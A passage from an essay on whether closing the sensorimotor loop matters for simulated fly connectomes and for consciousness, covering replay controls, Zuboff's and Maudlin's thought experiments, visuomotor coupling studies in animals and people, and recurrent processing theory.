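Minnick and colleagues had already stated much of this. They write that their two hand-written rules set the scope of their claims about the embodied fly, and that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. On their account, the wiring supplies the valence, which reaches the output neurons through four layers of measured connections and falls by more than 90% when the team scrambles those connections. They also list results that don't depend on the odour rule, including the tests without a body and the output replay. These points defend the paper's discussion section fairly well, but they defend the abstract less well. It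 says that navigation "needs the measured wiring", whereas navigation in the rebuild no longer needed that wiring once its output was replaced with a 1.

Even the valence result depends partly on the interface. Muñoz Arias also ran a male fly's connectome and divided each network's valence by that network's own resting level instead of the fixed 37.35. The scrambled network then kept a high valence and reached 23.6 sources, more than the intact network's 19.7. Regardless of how valence is scaled, the real wiring carries strong activity from the smell receptors to the mushroom body's output neurons and the scrambled wiring doesn't. An experimenter could show this with an open-loop query, by stimulating the receptors and counting spikes.

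### A closed loop in which feedback does nothing

Muñoz Arias built a different controller, which has no odour rule. The fly walks with a ready-made stepping program, as the other flies do, but three types of descending neuron control its speed, turning and reversing. For the fly to find food by smell, the network would have to compute the direction.

The female fly's network reached 5.0 odour sources when run live, and a replay of its output reached 4.4, a difference well within chance. With the male's network, the replay did slightly better than the live run. The female's network beat a random walk because of the shape of its path, and smell contributed nothing. In a separate test with a source 15 millimetres away, the odour at the two antennae differed by less than 1 percent, too little for either network to steer by. The rule that Minnick and colleagues wrote multiplies that difference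 by 500.

This loop is closed by any reasonable definition, because the fly's movements change the odour levels fed back into the network. Yet the fly finds as much food when the network gets no feedback. So a closed loop doesn't establish that the feedback contributes to the behaviour, and an output replay is an easy way to check whether it does.

The same study has a better example of feedback that works through the wiring. When the program pushed on a leg joint, simulated position sensors excited sensory neurons, and the network activated the motor neurons that resist the push. The joint moved 27 percent less in the male and 12 percent less in the female than it did with the motors off. Muñoz Arias then replaced the simulated muscles with other actuators, including a geared electric motor, and the reflex still worked in 39 of 40 settings. In one set of tests on the male's network, the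 reflex was stronger than in every scrambled network, even though the scrambling either kept each neuron's cell type or changed only the strengths of its connections.

No hand-written rule sets the direction in which the leg pushes back, but the reflex still depends on the engineer's choices. The sensory neurons' maximum firing rate of 200 spikes per second is a guess, and at 100 the reflex didn't appear. Even with a working reflex, the wiring alone never held the fly's body upright, and the body tipped over when all six legs were on the ground.

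### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

The interface contributes even more to the behavior when an engineer trains it. After Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington published a "digital sphinx", a simulated fly body connected to the wiring of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. The team sent signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons in a random arrangement. A separate artificial network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The team trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to match the movements of real flies, and the body walked very realistically.

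The worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs, so the skill must come from the decoder. The sphinx is also a closed loop, because the legs' rhythmic movements drive rhythmic activity in the worm's neurons. But neither the convincing walk nor the rhythmic activity is evidence of how worms or flies work. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that even about 300 neurons give a trained decoder enough to work with, and that researchers should check whether a randomly connected network does as well.

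The sphinx shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence about a brain model whenever training has shaped the part between the brain and the legs. It doesn't refute Minnick and colleagues, whose interface had no trained part and whose scrambled networks mostly failed. It also isn't an exact copy of Eon's arrangement, in which people chose the links from neurons to commands by hand and training shaped the walking controllers.

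An interface can also make a network do things that no fly does. The male fly's connectome, with more than 166,000 neurons, appeared on 3 September 2026. Gil (2026), in *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain*, reported that programmers had it playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64* within days. Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, adds parallel parking, bitcoin trading and cutting doner kebab. Flies have no neurons for buying bitcoin, so somebody must have decided which activity would count as an order to buy.

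### Where the evidence has to come from

These experiments suggest three tests of what a neural model contributes to a loop. If a scrambled network does equally well, the particular wiring is irrelevant to the task. If a replay of the network's output does equally well, the feedback is irrelevant. If the task still succeeds when the output is replaced with a constant, the network's moment-to-moment activity is irrelevant too. The odour-finding fly of Minnick and colleagues does worse with a scrambled network or a replayed output, but still succeeds with a constant one, which is why it could look so much like a brain navigating by smell. The leg reflex is simpler, but its feedback does pass through the neurons.

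A functionalist who counts the body and the world as part of the relevant system can reply that the whole loop navigates, whichever part steers. That is true, but a few lines of arithmetic do most of the steering, and they would steer equally well if a constant replaced the brain model. Enactive theories may require more of a body than this, and a legal rule that treated all closed loops alike would also cover the loop with the constant.

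Evidence about the brain model itself has to come from its internal activity. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's fly shows the head-direction signal found in living flies, a patch of activity that moves round a ring of neurons as the animal turns. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes a similar check. A closed loop would be useful because the network would control the body's turns, and researchers could see whether the patch follows them. The check measures the neurons' activity, so a walking controller could not make up for a network that lacks the signal.

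## Replaying the inputs of a closed-loop run

When Minnick and colleagues replayed their simulated fly's leg commands, the body moved without the network. An input replay instead runs the network without the body. Someone records everything the network receives during a closed-loop run, disconnects its outputs from the body and feeds it the recording. This is open-loop use, but if the replay starts from the same state, every neuron in the model does exactly what it did at the same point in the original run. Anyone who thinks that closing the loop matters for consciousness has to explain how it could matter when the neurons' activity is identical.

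### Why the activity repeats

In a deterministic model, the update rule f allows only one next state for each combination of state and input. Two runs that begin in the same state therefore go through the same sequence of states for as long as their inputs match. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define a deterministic system as one in which the starting state and the history of inputs together fix every later state.

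The starting state has to include everything the model carries forward. For the simulated flies that learned to avoid an odour, that means the weakened synapses and any activity left over from earlier. If the model uses random noise, the replay must repeat the noise too. This is usually easy in software, because a program's random numbers come from a formula whose starting value can be stored. Nobody could do the same for every molecular event in living tissue. The neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, suggest reproducing only the noise's effects on each neuron's voltage, but an experimenter would then have to control every neuron, and the procedure would no longer be an input replay.

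### An example with two numbers

Let x be the activity of a very small model, and let p be how far a piece of food lies to one side of its simulated body. At each step the model keeps half of its old activity and adds the input p. The body then turns by half of the new activity, which changes p:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + p(t)

p(t+1) = p(t) − 0.5x(t+1)

The run starts with x = 0 and p = 1. The activity x becomes 1, and the body's turn reduces p to 0.5. Then x is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 again, and p falls to 0. Next, x is 0.5 and p is −0.25, so the body has turned slightly too far. The fourth value of x is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Over the four steps, the model has received the inputs 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.25. If we remove the body and feed the model those four numbers from a file, x again takes the values 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.

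| How the model runs | Values of x | Values of x if something adds 1 to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 2, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Input replay | 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0.25 |
| Input replay, with x reset to 0 before each input | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 | 1, 1.5, 0, −0.25 |
| Recorded values written directly into x | 1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 2, 0.5, 0 |

Resetting x changes the activity, so that the model just copies its input. Cutting the feedback changes the activity only if something disturbs the model. For example, if a disturbance makes x 2 instead of 1 at the second step, the body in the closed loop turns too far and the next input is −0.5. In the replay, the next input is still 0, because the recorded inputs don't depend on x.

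When the inputs are held the same, feedback therefore affects only what the model would do after a disturbance, but persistent state affects what it actually does. The result doesn't extend to ordinary queries, because a cortex model that starts each short clip from a blank state will generally pass through different states from one that has been running for an hour. That difference could matter for consciousness whether or not feedback does.

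### The argument from replay

The argument about consciousness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any experience a model has during a run depends only on its internal activity and on how its parts cause that activity.
2. An exact input replay has the same internal activity as the closed-loop run.
3. The model's parts cause that activity in the same way in both.
4. So if the closed-loop run involves an experience, the replay involves the same one.

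For a deterministic program, the two claims about replay are true. The dispute is about whether experience depends only on what goes on inside the model. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) defends a similar principle for people, that what someone experiences at a given time depends entirely on their brain activity at that time. He points out that stimulating particular areas of the brain can produce pains and visual experiences that correspond to nothing in the outside world.

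The argument doesn't show that any model is conscious. Someone sure that a program reading from a file feels nothing can use the same reasoning to conclude that the closed-loop fly feels nothing either. But if a closed-loop run did involve suffering, and experience depends only on internal activity and its causes, each replay of the inputs would cause the same suffering again, and there would be no body on the screen to show it.

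### Forcing every neuron to fire

The best-known replay arguments concern a more drastic procedure, in which the experimenter imposes recorded activity on each neuron. Zuboff (1981), in *The Story of a Brain*, imagines scientists who keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by inducing the right patterns of firing. When a watchman splits the brain in two, the scientists fit each half with an "impulse cartridge", which supplies the signals the other half would have sent. A colleague named Cassander worries that a single experience might require the halves to cause activity in each other, which they no longer do. The others ask how the neurons could detect any difference.

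They keep dividing the brain until, ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. Then one attendant notices that if neither the neurons' positions nor their causal connections matter, the required firings are already happening in the head of anyone standing nearby. Almost any experience would then exist almost anywhere, and nobody could trust the experiences that had led them to believe in brains.

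Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, turn the story into a thought experiment. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records the activity of every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then use electrodes to force each neuron to repeat its recorded firing, overriding all other influences. She presses the button again, but does she see green? Next they block every synapse, which makes no difference to the firing. Finally they cut out her visual cortex and continue the replay in all the pieces. If she sees green at every stage, then scattered neurons could have an experience, but if she doesn't see it even in the first replay, consciousness needs more than the right firing.

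The obvious candidate is the causal interaction between neurons, which the electrodes override from the start. Gidon and colleagues ask why the brain should be special, since a heart would still pump blood if electrodes drove each of its cells. The brain may be special because pumping depends on what the muscle does to the blood, whereas a functionalist thinks experience depends on how the brain's states cause one another.

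Maudlin's answer to Zuboff is roughly that the scattered neurons no longer run the original program. In a normal brain, it may be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. Once B has a cartridge, it fires whether or not A does. The last row of the table is a small example. Writing the recorded values into x makes the disturbance disappear at the next step, because x no longer depends on its own past.

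An input replay leaves those internal causes intact, so someone can deny that the woman with electrodes in every neuron sees green and still accept that an input replay preserves experience.

### Responses that the run never called for

One could resist the argument by saying that experience also depends on counterfactuals, or what would have happened in other circumstances. Functionalists have good reason to care about these, because a program is a set of rules for every possible input, and a device that can only go through one fixed sequence isn't running it. Kanai and Ma's example is a trace player, which stores the outputs of a single run and displays them in order. It would match the original on that run but fail on almost any other.

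But the model still applies the rule f during an input replay, so it isn't a trace player. If the file had contained a different input, the model would have responded to it as usual. *Does neural computation feel like something?* illustrates this with glasses that make everything look green. The wearer's brain receives the same input whatever she looks at, but it computes as it always did. An input replay removes a counterfactual about the surroundings, that a different output would have led to a different next input. Anyone who rejects the argument on these grounds has to claim that experience depends on how the body would have reacted to outputs the model never produced.

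Maudlin's main thought experiment shows how strange that sort of dependence can be. He imagines Klara, a clockwork computer that stores data in water troughs, each either full or empty, and runs a program that supposedly produces a toothache. For one run, he works out which troughs Klara would use, lines them up in order and sends a simple arm along the row to fill and empty them as Klara would have. The arm moves the same way whatever the data, so it computes nothing interesting. He then connects a copy of Klara to each trough, with a block of wood jamming its gears at the matching point in the program. If the water in a trough is ever at an unexpected level, a float pulls out the block and starts that copy.

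The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, would respond correctly to any data, so it counts as running the program. But on the expected data, only the arm operates. Hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them, would make the copies jam if they ever started. Olympia would then no longer run the program, and a computational theory implies that the toothache would be gone. Maudlin finds this incredible because the physical activity would be exactly the same. He compares it to removing pinball pins that the ball never goes near. That changes where the ball would have gone after a different launch, but not its actual path or the physical explanation for that path.

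An engineer could build an Olympia for the simulated fly. A program would feed the network its recorded inputs and check each output against the recording, while a copy of the simulated body stayed paused. If an output ever differed, the program would start the body from its recorded position at that step and let it supply the inputs from then on. In the example with two numbers, adding 1 to x would lead to 2, 0.5 and −0.5, as in the closed loop. In an undisturbed run the body never moves. Anyone who thinks the missing counterfactuals matter would have to conclude that this run involves the fly's experience, and that deleting the paused body would end it. I doubt many people would accept that.

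*Does neural computation feel like something?* reports a simulation with the opposite arrangement, in which a device is ready to prevent every response except one. A green light made all five neurons of a small network fire, while a red or blue light made only one fire. The team recorded the response to green and attached a simulated clamp to each neuron, which would inject current whenever the voltage departed from the recording. With a red light, the clamps forced the network to repeat the green response. With a green light, they injected no current and the neurons excited one another as usual, but the network could no longer have responded differently to another colour. If consciousness depends on computation, and computation depends on how the network would respond to other inputs, then the clamps changed the network's consciousness without changing its activity. Integrated information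 theory has a similar implication, because it ties consciousness to what a system could do.

Kanai and Ma reply to Olympia that a counterfactual matters only if the part that supports it is also active in the actual run. They mistakenly name the arm as the idle part, when the idle parts are the copies of Klara, but their principle is still clear. The principle excludes the copies and presumably the paused body too. It is less clear how to apply it to real brains, where many neurons are silent at any moment and their silence may affect what the others do.

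Anyone who gives this reply also gives up the idea that having the right set of responses is enough for consciousness, whatever supports them. Maudlin would probably welcome this, since he finds a functionalism based on active causes far more plausible than one based only on the program. When a fly model runs on replayed inputs, the active causes inside its network are the same as in the closed loop.

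### Actual contact with a world

Someone could instead say that experience depends on an actual connection to a world. The paused body is no problem for this view, because a body in a real closed loop supplies inputs at every step and the paused one supplies none.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? A Framework for Classifying Objections and Constraints* (2025) lists interaction as one of the features of a computer's architecture that might matter for consciousness. The traditional definition of an algorithm leaves out cases in which later inputs depend on earlier outputs. The paper responds that practical software already interacts, since it keeps receiving inputs during a computation. But a model in an input replay also keeps receiving inputs, so this can't be what distinguishes a replay from a closed-loop run.

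Kanai and Ma allow for a stronger version of the view. If a theory treats the body and its surroundings as part of the conscious system, a simulation has to reproduce their causal structure too. An input replay then fails for the same reason a trace player does, except that the missing mechanism is in the world instead of the brain.

The difficulty is that the loss would not affect the model. Suppose a program switches the model's inputs from the live body to an identical recording halfway through a run. No neuron behaves differently, then or later. If the model could talk, it would describe its experience in the same words and have the same thoughts about it. It is hard to believe that experience could change without affecting what the subject thinks or says, and Chalmers's case for computational functionalism relies on much the same intuition.

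Hofstadter and Dennett (1981), who published Zuboff's story in *The Mind's I*, give a different reason for thinking the real world matters. They ask where the cartridges would get their signals. They compare inventing a convincing stream of experience to making up ten channels of realistic television without filming anything, and they think only the real world contains enough information. This is a good objection to inventing the inputs, but a replay uses inputs that the closed-loop run has already produced, and for a simulated fly these can be stored in a file.

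Zuboff's story poses a more serious problem for the argument from replay. When the scientists attach the first cartridges, each half of the brain is in effect undergoing an input replay, since its own neurons still excite one another and only the signals from the other half come from a stored program. If a recording can replace the body without loss, it is fair to ask why it can't replace half the brain, then three quarters, and eventually all but one neuron. Pointing out that the remaining neurons receive the same signals either way doesn't answer this, because the scientists used the same reasoning at every step until the neurons were scattered.

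Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to draw the boundary around the whole neural model. They could say that an experience depends on processes that run through both halves of the brain, and that the body, like a screen, only supplies those processes with input. That seems reasonable for seeing a green light, but less obvious for hunger, balance or the feeling of moving a leg, where the body and the brain continually affect each other.

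## What living brains show when the loop is cut

Experiments on animals and people can show what happens to a nervous system that receives sensory input without controlling it. They can't reproduce the input replay used with a fly model, because nobody can give a living brain exactly the same inputs twice.

Coupling, meaning that an animal's movements change what it senses, could matter in three ways. It would have a developmental role if a brain had to experience the results of its own movements to wire itself normally. It would have a momentary role if the same sight caused different brain activity depending on whether the animal's own movement had produced it. It would have a constitutive role if experience at any given moment required coupling at that moment. A developmental role doesn't imply a constitutive one, because a brain that needed coupling to develop might still have experiences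 without it later.

### Animals that grew up without control

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism transferred its movements to a carriage carrying the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what they saw. Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the apparent drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

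In a later experiment, Hein and others let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode in the carriage. The same kitten then passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. Riding making the kittens generally timid or slow to react can't explain this difference.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result, and in 1988 the psychologist Richard Walk and his team suggested that the kittens in the carriage may have paid too little attention. The team let some kittens that couldn't walk around watch toy cars race on a track, and these kittens learned to judge depth. All of these tests measured how well vision guided movement, so a kitten that stepped out over the drop may still have had visual experiences.

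Researchers have since used the same design in virtual reality to study the brains of mice. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes this work, which Attinger did with Bo Wang and Georg Keller and first published in 2017. The mice lived in darkness from birth except for six two-hour sessions, in which they ran on a ball in front of a screen showing a corridor with striped walls. In each pair of mice, one mouse's running moved the corridor on both screens, so the second mouse saw the same film but couldn't affect it.

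The team then put both groups in a closed loop, recorded from the primary visual cortex and occasionally froze the corridor for one second while the mouse was running. In mice that had previously controlled the corridor, 38 percent of 2,259 excitatory neurons responded to the freeze, compared with 20 percent of 2,104 in mice that had not. Neurons in the two groups responded about equally when the mice began to run and when a replayed corridor began to move. Running and visual signals therefore both reached the cortex in mice without coupled experience, but their cortex combined them differently.

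Widmer, O'Toole and Keller (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, traced this effect to plasticity in the visual cortex itself. In mice that had not yet seen anything, they removed a receptor from the visual cortex that many forms of plasticity depend on. The mice's neurons later responded less to freezes, and the mice were worse at learning to guide their movements by sight in a task. Mice that lost the receptor later in life could still learn such a task.

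The effects of uncoupled rearing don't seem to be permanent. The differences between Attinger's two groups largely disappeared over eight days that included closed-loop sessions and ordinary life in a lit cage. A separate set of mice from both rearing conditions learned to steer through a virtual environment in six one-hour sessions.

This is good evidence that coupling plays a role in development, at least in how vision and movement work together. Coupling has a developmental effect only if it changes connections, and the connections in Eon's fly are largely fixed. Running it in a body for a year would therefore do little that development does, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a model experiences by closing the loop. But the model's wiring diagram comes from an adult fly that had already spent its life moving about, so it may include whatever coupled experience did to that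 fly's synapses.

### Neurons that play Pong

Coupling also affects learning in neurons that never belonged to a whole brain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which Brett Kagan and his team grew rodent or human cortical neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a version of the video game *Pong*. Each grid held roughly a million cells, according to *Playing Brains* (2023), an ethical analysis of the work. Electrodes in one region signaled the ball's position to the cells, and activity in another region moved the paddle.

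After a hit, the neurons received a predictable burst of stimulation, and after a miss they received an unpredictable one. Within about five minutes, cultures given this feedback were keeping the ball in play for longer. Control cultures still received information about the ball, but after a miss they either got no stimulation or the game went on as if nothing had happened, and they didn't improve in the same way.

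In their conclusion, Kagan's team describe the behaviour of the cultures as "intelligent and sentient". In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected to both words in a reply in the same journal. Kagan's team used "sentient" in a technical sense, for a system that responds to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, many things are sentient, including the simulated flies that learned to avoid an odour. The experiment didn't test whether the cells felt anything, which people writing guidelines for research on lab-grown neural tissue would need to know.

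Later work from the same project has focused on learning. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the cultures with artificial networks trained by deep reinforcement learning. When the artificial networks could play only as much as the cultures did, the cultures learned more from each game. This result concerns plasticity and has no bearing on whether a culture has experiences while it plays.

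### When the view stops and the legs don't

Evidence for a momentary role comes mainly from experiments that freeze the view. In 2012 Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener reported that some neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond strongly when the scene stops moving while the mouse is still running. When they replayed the same visual flow to a stationary mouse, the same stop caused a smaller response. They interpreted the difference as a prediction error, meaning that the brain expects running to make the scene move and these neurons signal when it doesn't.

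Attinger and his colleagues proposed a simple circuit for this. If R is running speed and V is the speed of the visual flow, a neuron's activity is roughly

activity = aR − bV, or zero if that is negative

where a and b are positive constants. With both set to 1, a mouse running at 10 through a corridor that moves at 10 produces no activity. If the corridor stops, the activity jumps to 10. If the corridor stops while the mouse is standing still, nothing happens. The team found a group of inhibitory neurons, the somatostatin cells, that visual flow excites and that could do the subtracting. When they switched these cells on with light, the response to a freeze disappeared, and when they switched them off it grew. The circuit is still only a small part of what these neurons do. A version with both running and flow explained about 6 percent of the variation in a typical neuron's activity, compared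 with 2 percent for flow alone and 3 percent for running alone.

*Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* (Muzzu and Saleem, 2021) offers an explanation that doesn't involve prediction. Many visual neurons prefer still or slow-moving patterns, so they should respond when a moving pattern stops. Running also amplifies visual responses. Together, these effects would produce a large response to a stop when the mouse is running and a small one when it is at rest.

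To test this, they showed mice striped patterns that drifted at a constant speed whatever the mice did, and stopped the pattern for one second in a quarter of the trials. Of 1,019 neurons, 345 reliably increased their activity at the stop and 270 reduced it. The increases were larger when the mouse was running, but about the same for all eight directions of drift, although running forwards makes the world appear to move in only one of them. The 2012 study's criterion would have classed 13 percent of the neurons as detecting a mismatch between running and vision, even though running never controlled the pattern.

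The subtraction and the amplified preference for still patterns both depend on how fast the mouse runs and how fast the scene moves, so both explanations predict the same response whether the running caused the flow or merely coincided with it. Testing for an effect of control requires comparing two running mice, only one of which controls the flow. Comparing a running mouse in a closed loop with a stationary mouse watching a replay can't isolate that effect, because the two also differ in running.

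In 2023 Keller's group made that comparison by reanalysing older recordings, including those from the mice raised in pairs. *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (Muzzu and Saleem, 2023) discusses the results. The table shows them beside the predictions.

| When the scene stops | Both explanations predict | Mice reared with control | Mice reared without control |
|---|---|---|---|
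| Closed loop, running | Strong response | Strongest | Stronger than at rest |
| Replay, running | Equally strong response | Intermediate | About the same as in closed loop |
| Replay, standing still | Weak response or none | Weakest | Weakest |

The middle row matters most. In mice that had grown up controlling the scene, cortex responded more strongly to the scene stopping when the mouse was in control than when it was running during a replay. Muzzu and Saleem accept that this convincingly demonstrates a mismatch signal in the neural population as a whole. They also point out that nobody had yet made the comparison for individual neurons, or in mice raised normally. Before the recordings, the mice in the reanalysis had seen only a striped corridor, for about 12 hours.

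So coupling probably has a momentary role, though a smaller one than the early experiments suggested. This is consistent with the argument that replaying a model's exact inputs leaves its activity unchanged. The experimenters replayed the film but not the signals from the mouse's legs and motor areas, so the brain as a whole received different inputs. Its internal state may have differed too. Yogesh and Keller (2025), in *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex*, found that the activity of nerve fibres carrying serotonin to visuomotor areas depends on whether running and vision have recently been coupled. A model would need a persistent state to reproduce that dependence.

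### People whose world jumps forward

In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) ran a version of the experiment on people, who, unlike mice, can describe what a freeze is like. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and a cap of electrodes and walked round an oval corridor, and every 10 to 15 seconds the view froze for half a second. The electrodes over the visual cortex recorded a strong response that peaked after 180 milliseconds. When participants sat down and watched a replay of their walk, the same freezes caused a much smaller response.

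Some participants said that the whole visual world had seemed to move. "The world suddenly flew forward!" one reported, although the picture had stopped. These reports are anecdotal, but they are the most direct evidence here that coupling affects people's moment-to-moment experience.

The old objection still partly applies, since participants walked in one condition and sat in the other. Solyga and colleagues reply that walking doesn't seem to have amplified visual responses in general, because the response when the view started moving again was about the same in both conditions. A replay watched while walking would be a better control but might be hard to arrange. Even when seated, about 23 percent of participants felt so sick at the start of the replay that the team stopped the recording.

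None of this shows that experience requires a closed loop. The seated participants still saw a corridor. Losing control changed how the scene looked to people in motion and perhaps made some of the seated participants feel ill, and feeling ill is itself an experience.

### What a model can't learn from passive viewing

Wang and colleagues' cortex model was trained on recordings from mice watching films that their running didn't change. The model could still have learned from the mice's running speed that running amplifies some responses, or even that certain neurons respond when a film stops and the mouse keeps running. But it can't have learned how much stronger that last response becomes when the mouse controls the scene.

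The gap comes from the data and could be filled. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (2025) describes an artificial network with layers modelled on those of the cortex. The network receives running speed as well as visual flow, and learns to predict the upcoming flow. When the flow stops unexpectedly, its upper layer produces an error signal that grows in proportion to running speed, as in mice. A cortex model fitted to closed-loop recordings might learn something similar. It could then produce the signal in open-loop use too, when given recordings of running and flow that do not match.

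### Experience with the loop open

A constitutive role is much harder to reconcile with ordinary human experience, because people have vivid experiences even when their movements change almost nothing. Dreaming is the most familiar case. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the brainstem blocks commands to nearly all the muscles, and the sleeper perceives little of what happens in the bedroom.

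Dreams also occur in the deeper, non-REM stages. Researchers study them by waking sleepers and asking what was going through their minds. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, summarise three such studies, in which people reported a dream after 12 to 45 percent of awakenings. Often they remembered having dreamed but not what about. After 22 to 50 percent of awakenings they reported no experience at all, so sleepers don't simply invent a dream whenever someone asks.

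A dreamer can seem to walk down a street and see the houses go by. The brain's activity at one moment affects the scene at the next, which is a kind of loop, but it stays inside the brain. In a model, this would be called recurrence rather than feedback through a body. A dreaming brain is therefore more like a network that generates its own input than like a cortex model that is shown a fixed film.

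Paralysis instead cuts the loop at movement and leaves the senses working. In an experiment published in 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with purified curare while they kept him breathing artificially. He stayed fully conscious and afterwards described what they had said and done. People with locked-in syndrome, who can usually move only their eyes, can remain conscious for years.

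These cases count strongly against the claim that experience requires muscles to be changing the senses at that moment, but they don't rule out weaker claims. Smith's brain could still affect his heart rate and register the result, and a sleeper's brain still regulates breathing and temperature. Everyone who has reported a dream or a period of paralysis had also spent years moving around beforehand, and enactive theorists tend to hold that such experiences draw on skills acquired that way. A model that has never had a body would lack both that history and the present loop, and no human case shows what happens when both are missing.

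### Half a brain cut off

In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect the diseased half of the brain and leave it in the skull. The operation, hemispherotomy, cuts that half's links to the other half, to the brainstem and to the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. The disconnected tissue keeps its blood supply, but it receives no signals from outside, except some about smell in certain patients, and it can't move any part of the body. The children stay conscious and, using the connected half, can talk about their experiences.

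In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue might be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nobody outside could learn of. If it were, experience at a given moment would require neither sensory input nor motor output.

All three also worked on the study by Colombo and colleagues, who examined electrical recordings from ten awake children before the operation and between about six months and three years after it. Seven had lost the connections to a whole hemisphere and three to a large part of one. The team measured how quickly the strength of the signal falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. If P is the power at frequency f, then approximately

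P(f) = c × f^s

where c is a constant and s is a negative number called the spectral exponent. The further s is below zero, the more the slow rhythms dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

In all ten children, s fell in the disconnected cortex after surgery. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, activity in the isolated cortex fell between the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while activity on the connected side of the same child's brain resembled wakefulness. The isolated cortex's slow waves were weaker and longer than in normal sleep, and it lacked the short bursts of faster activity known as spindles. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably reduced or absent.

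Brain scans had left more room for doubt. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found that regions of the isolated hemisphere still worked together as networks. A computer classifier matched the pattern most closely to that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. More recently, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reported that one of these networks, which is active when people daydream or think about themselves, survives the operation. This could be a sign of consciousness, but Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can also persist under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, and can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences, so its presence is weak evidence either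 way.

The slow waves are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive, because people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite having very prominent slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp could also miss a small region that is awake. Colombo and colleagues suggest recording from inside the isolated tissue, or stimulating it with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex its response is.

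Even if the isolated hemisphere feels nothing, the missing loop may not be the reason. The operation also cuts off the brainstem signals that keep the cortex awake. Colombo and colleagues think the loss of input from below the cortex is the main cause of the slow waves, partly because the connected hemisphere also lost its links to the other half, but its activity didn't slow down. Slices of cortex in a dish produce similar waves. A cortex model, by contrast, is trained on data from awake mice, so it keeps predicting waking activity as long as someone gives it input.

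A fairer test of the constitutive claim would use a human cortex that was cut off from the senses and muscles but still received those waking signals. No operation produces this condition. A large dose of ketamine may come closest. It leaves people unresponsive to their surroundings, and once it wears off, many describe having had long, vivid dreams.

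## Recurrent processing theory

According to recurrent processing theory, experience arises from signals that pass back and forth inside the cortex, so the theory can easily allow for vivid dreams under ketamine. If the theory is right, closing a loop through a body matters much less for consciousness than the model's internal loops.

### The sweep and the return

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed the theory, at first with Pieter Roelfsema. When an image reaches the eye, signals pass from the primary visual cortex, V1, to areas that respond to increasingly complex things, such as shapes and faces. Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, estimates that each level takes 10 milliseconds. After 100 to 150 milliseconds the signals have reached the whole brain, which is already preparing possible movements. Lamme calls this one-way flow of signals the feedforward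 sweep and thinks it is unconscious, even when it activates neurons that respond only to faces.

Higher areas also send signals back to lower ones, and cells within an area influence their neighbours. Because of this recurrent processing, a cell's response to a small part of the image can depend on the rest of the image. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes an experiment in which awake monkeys saw a square patch of short lines on a background of lines tilted the other way. About 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, neurons in V1 responded to the tilt of the lines. At about 80 milliseconds the same neurons responded to the edges of the square, and at about 120 milliseconds they distinguished the square from its background. When researchers removed the higher visual areas, the neurons still responded to tilt and edges but no longer distinguished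 the square from its background.

In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), Lamme and Roelfsema proposed that the feedforward sweep probably can't produce visual awareness by itself. Lamme later went further and claimed that recurrent processing is enough for an experience, even if it stays within the visual areas and the person can't report seeing anything.

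### Masks, magnetic pulses and anaesthetics

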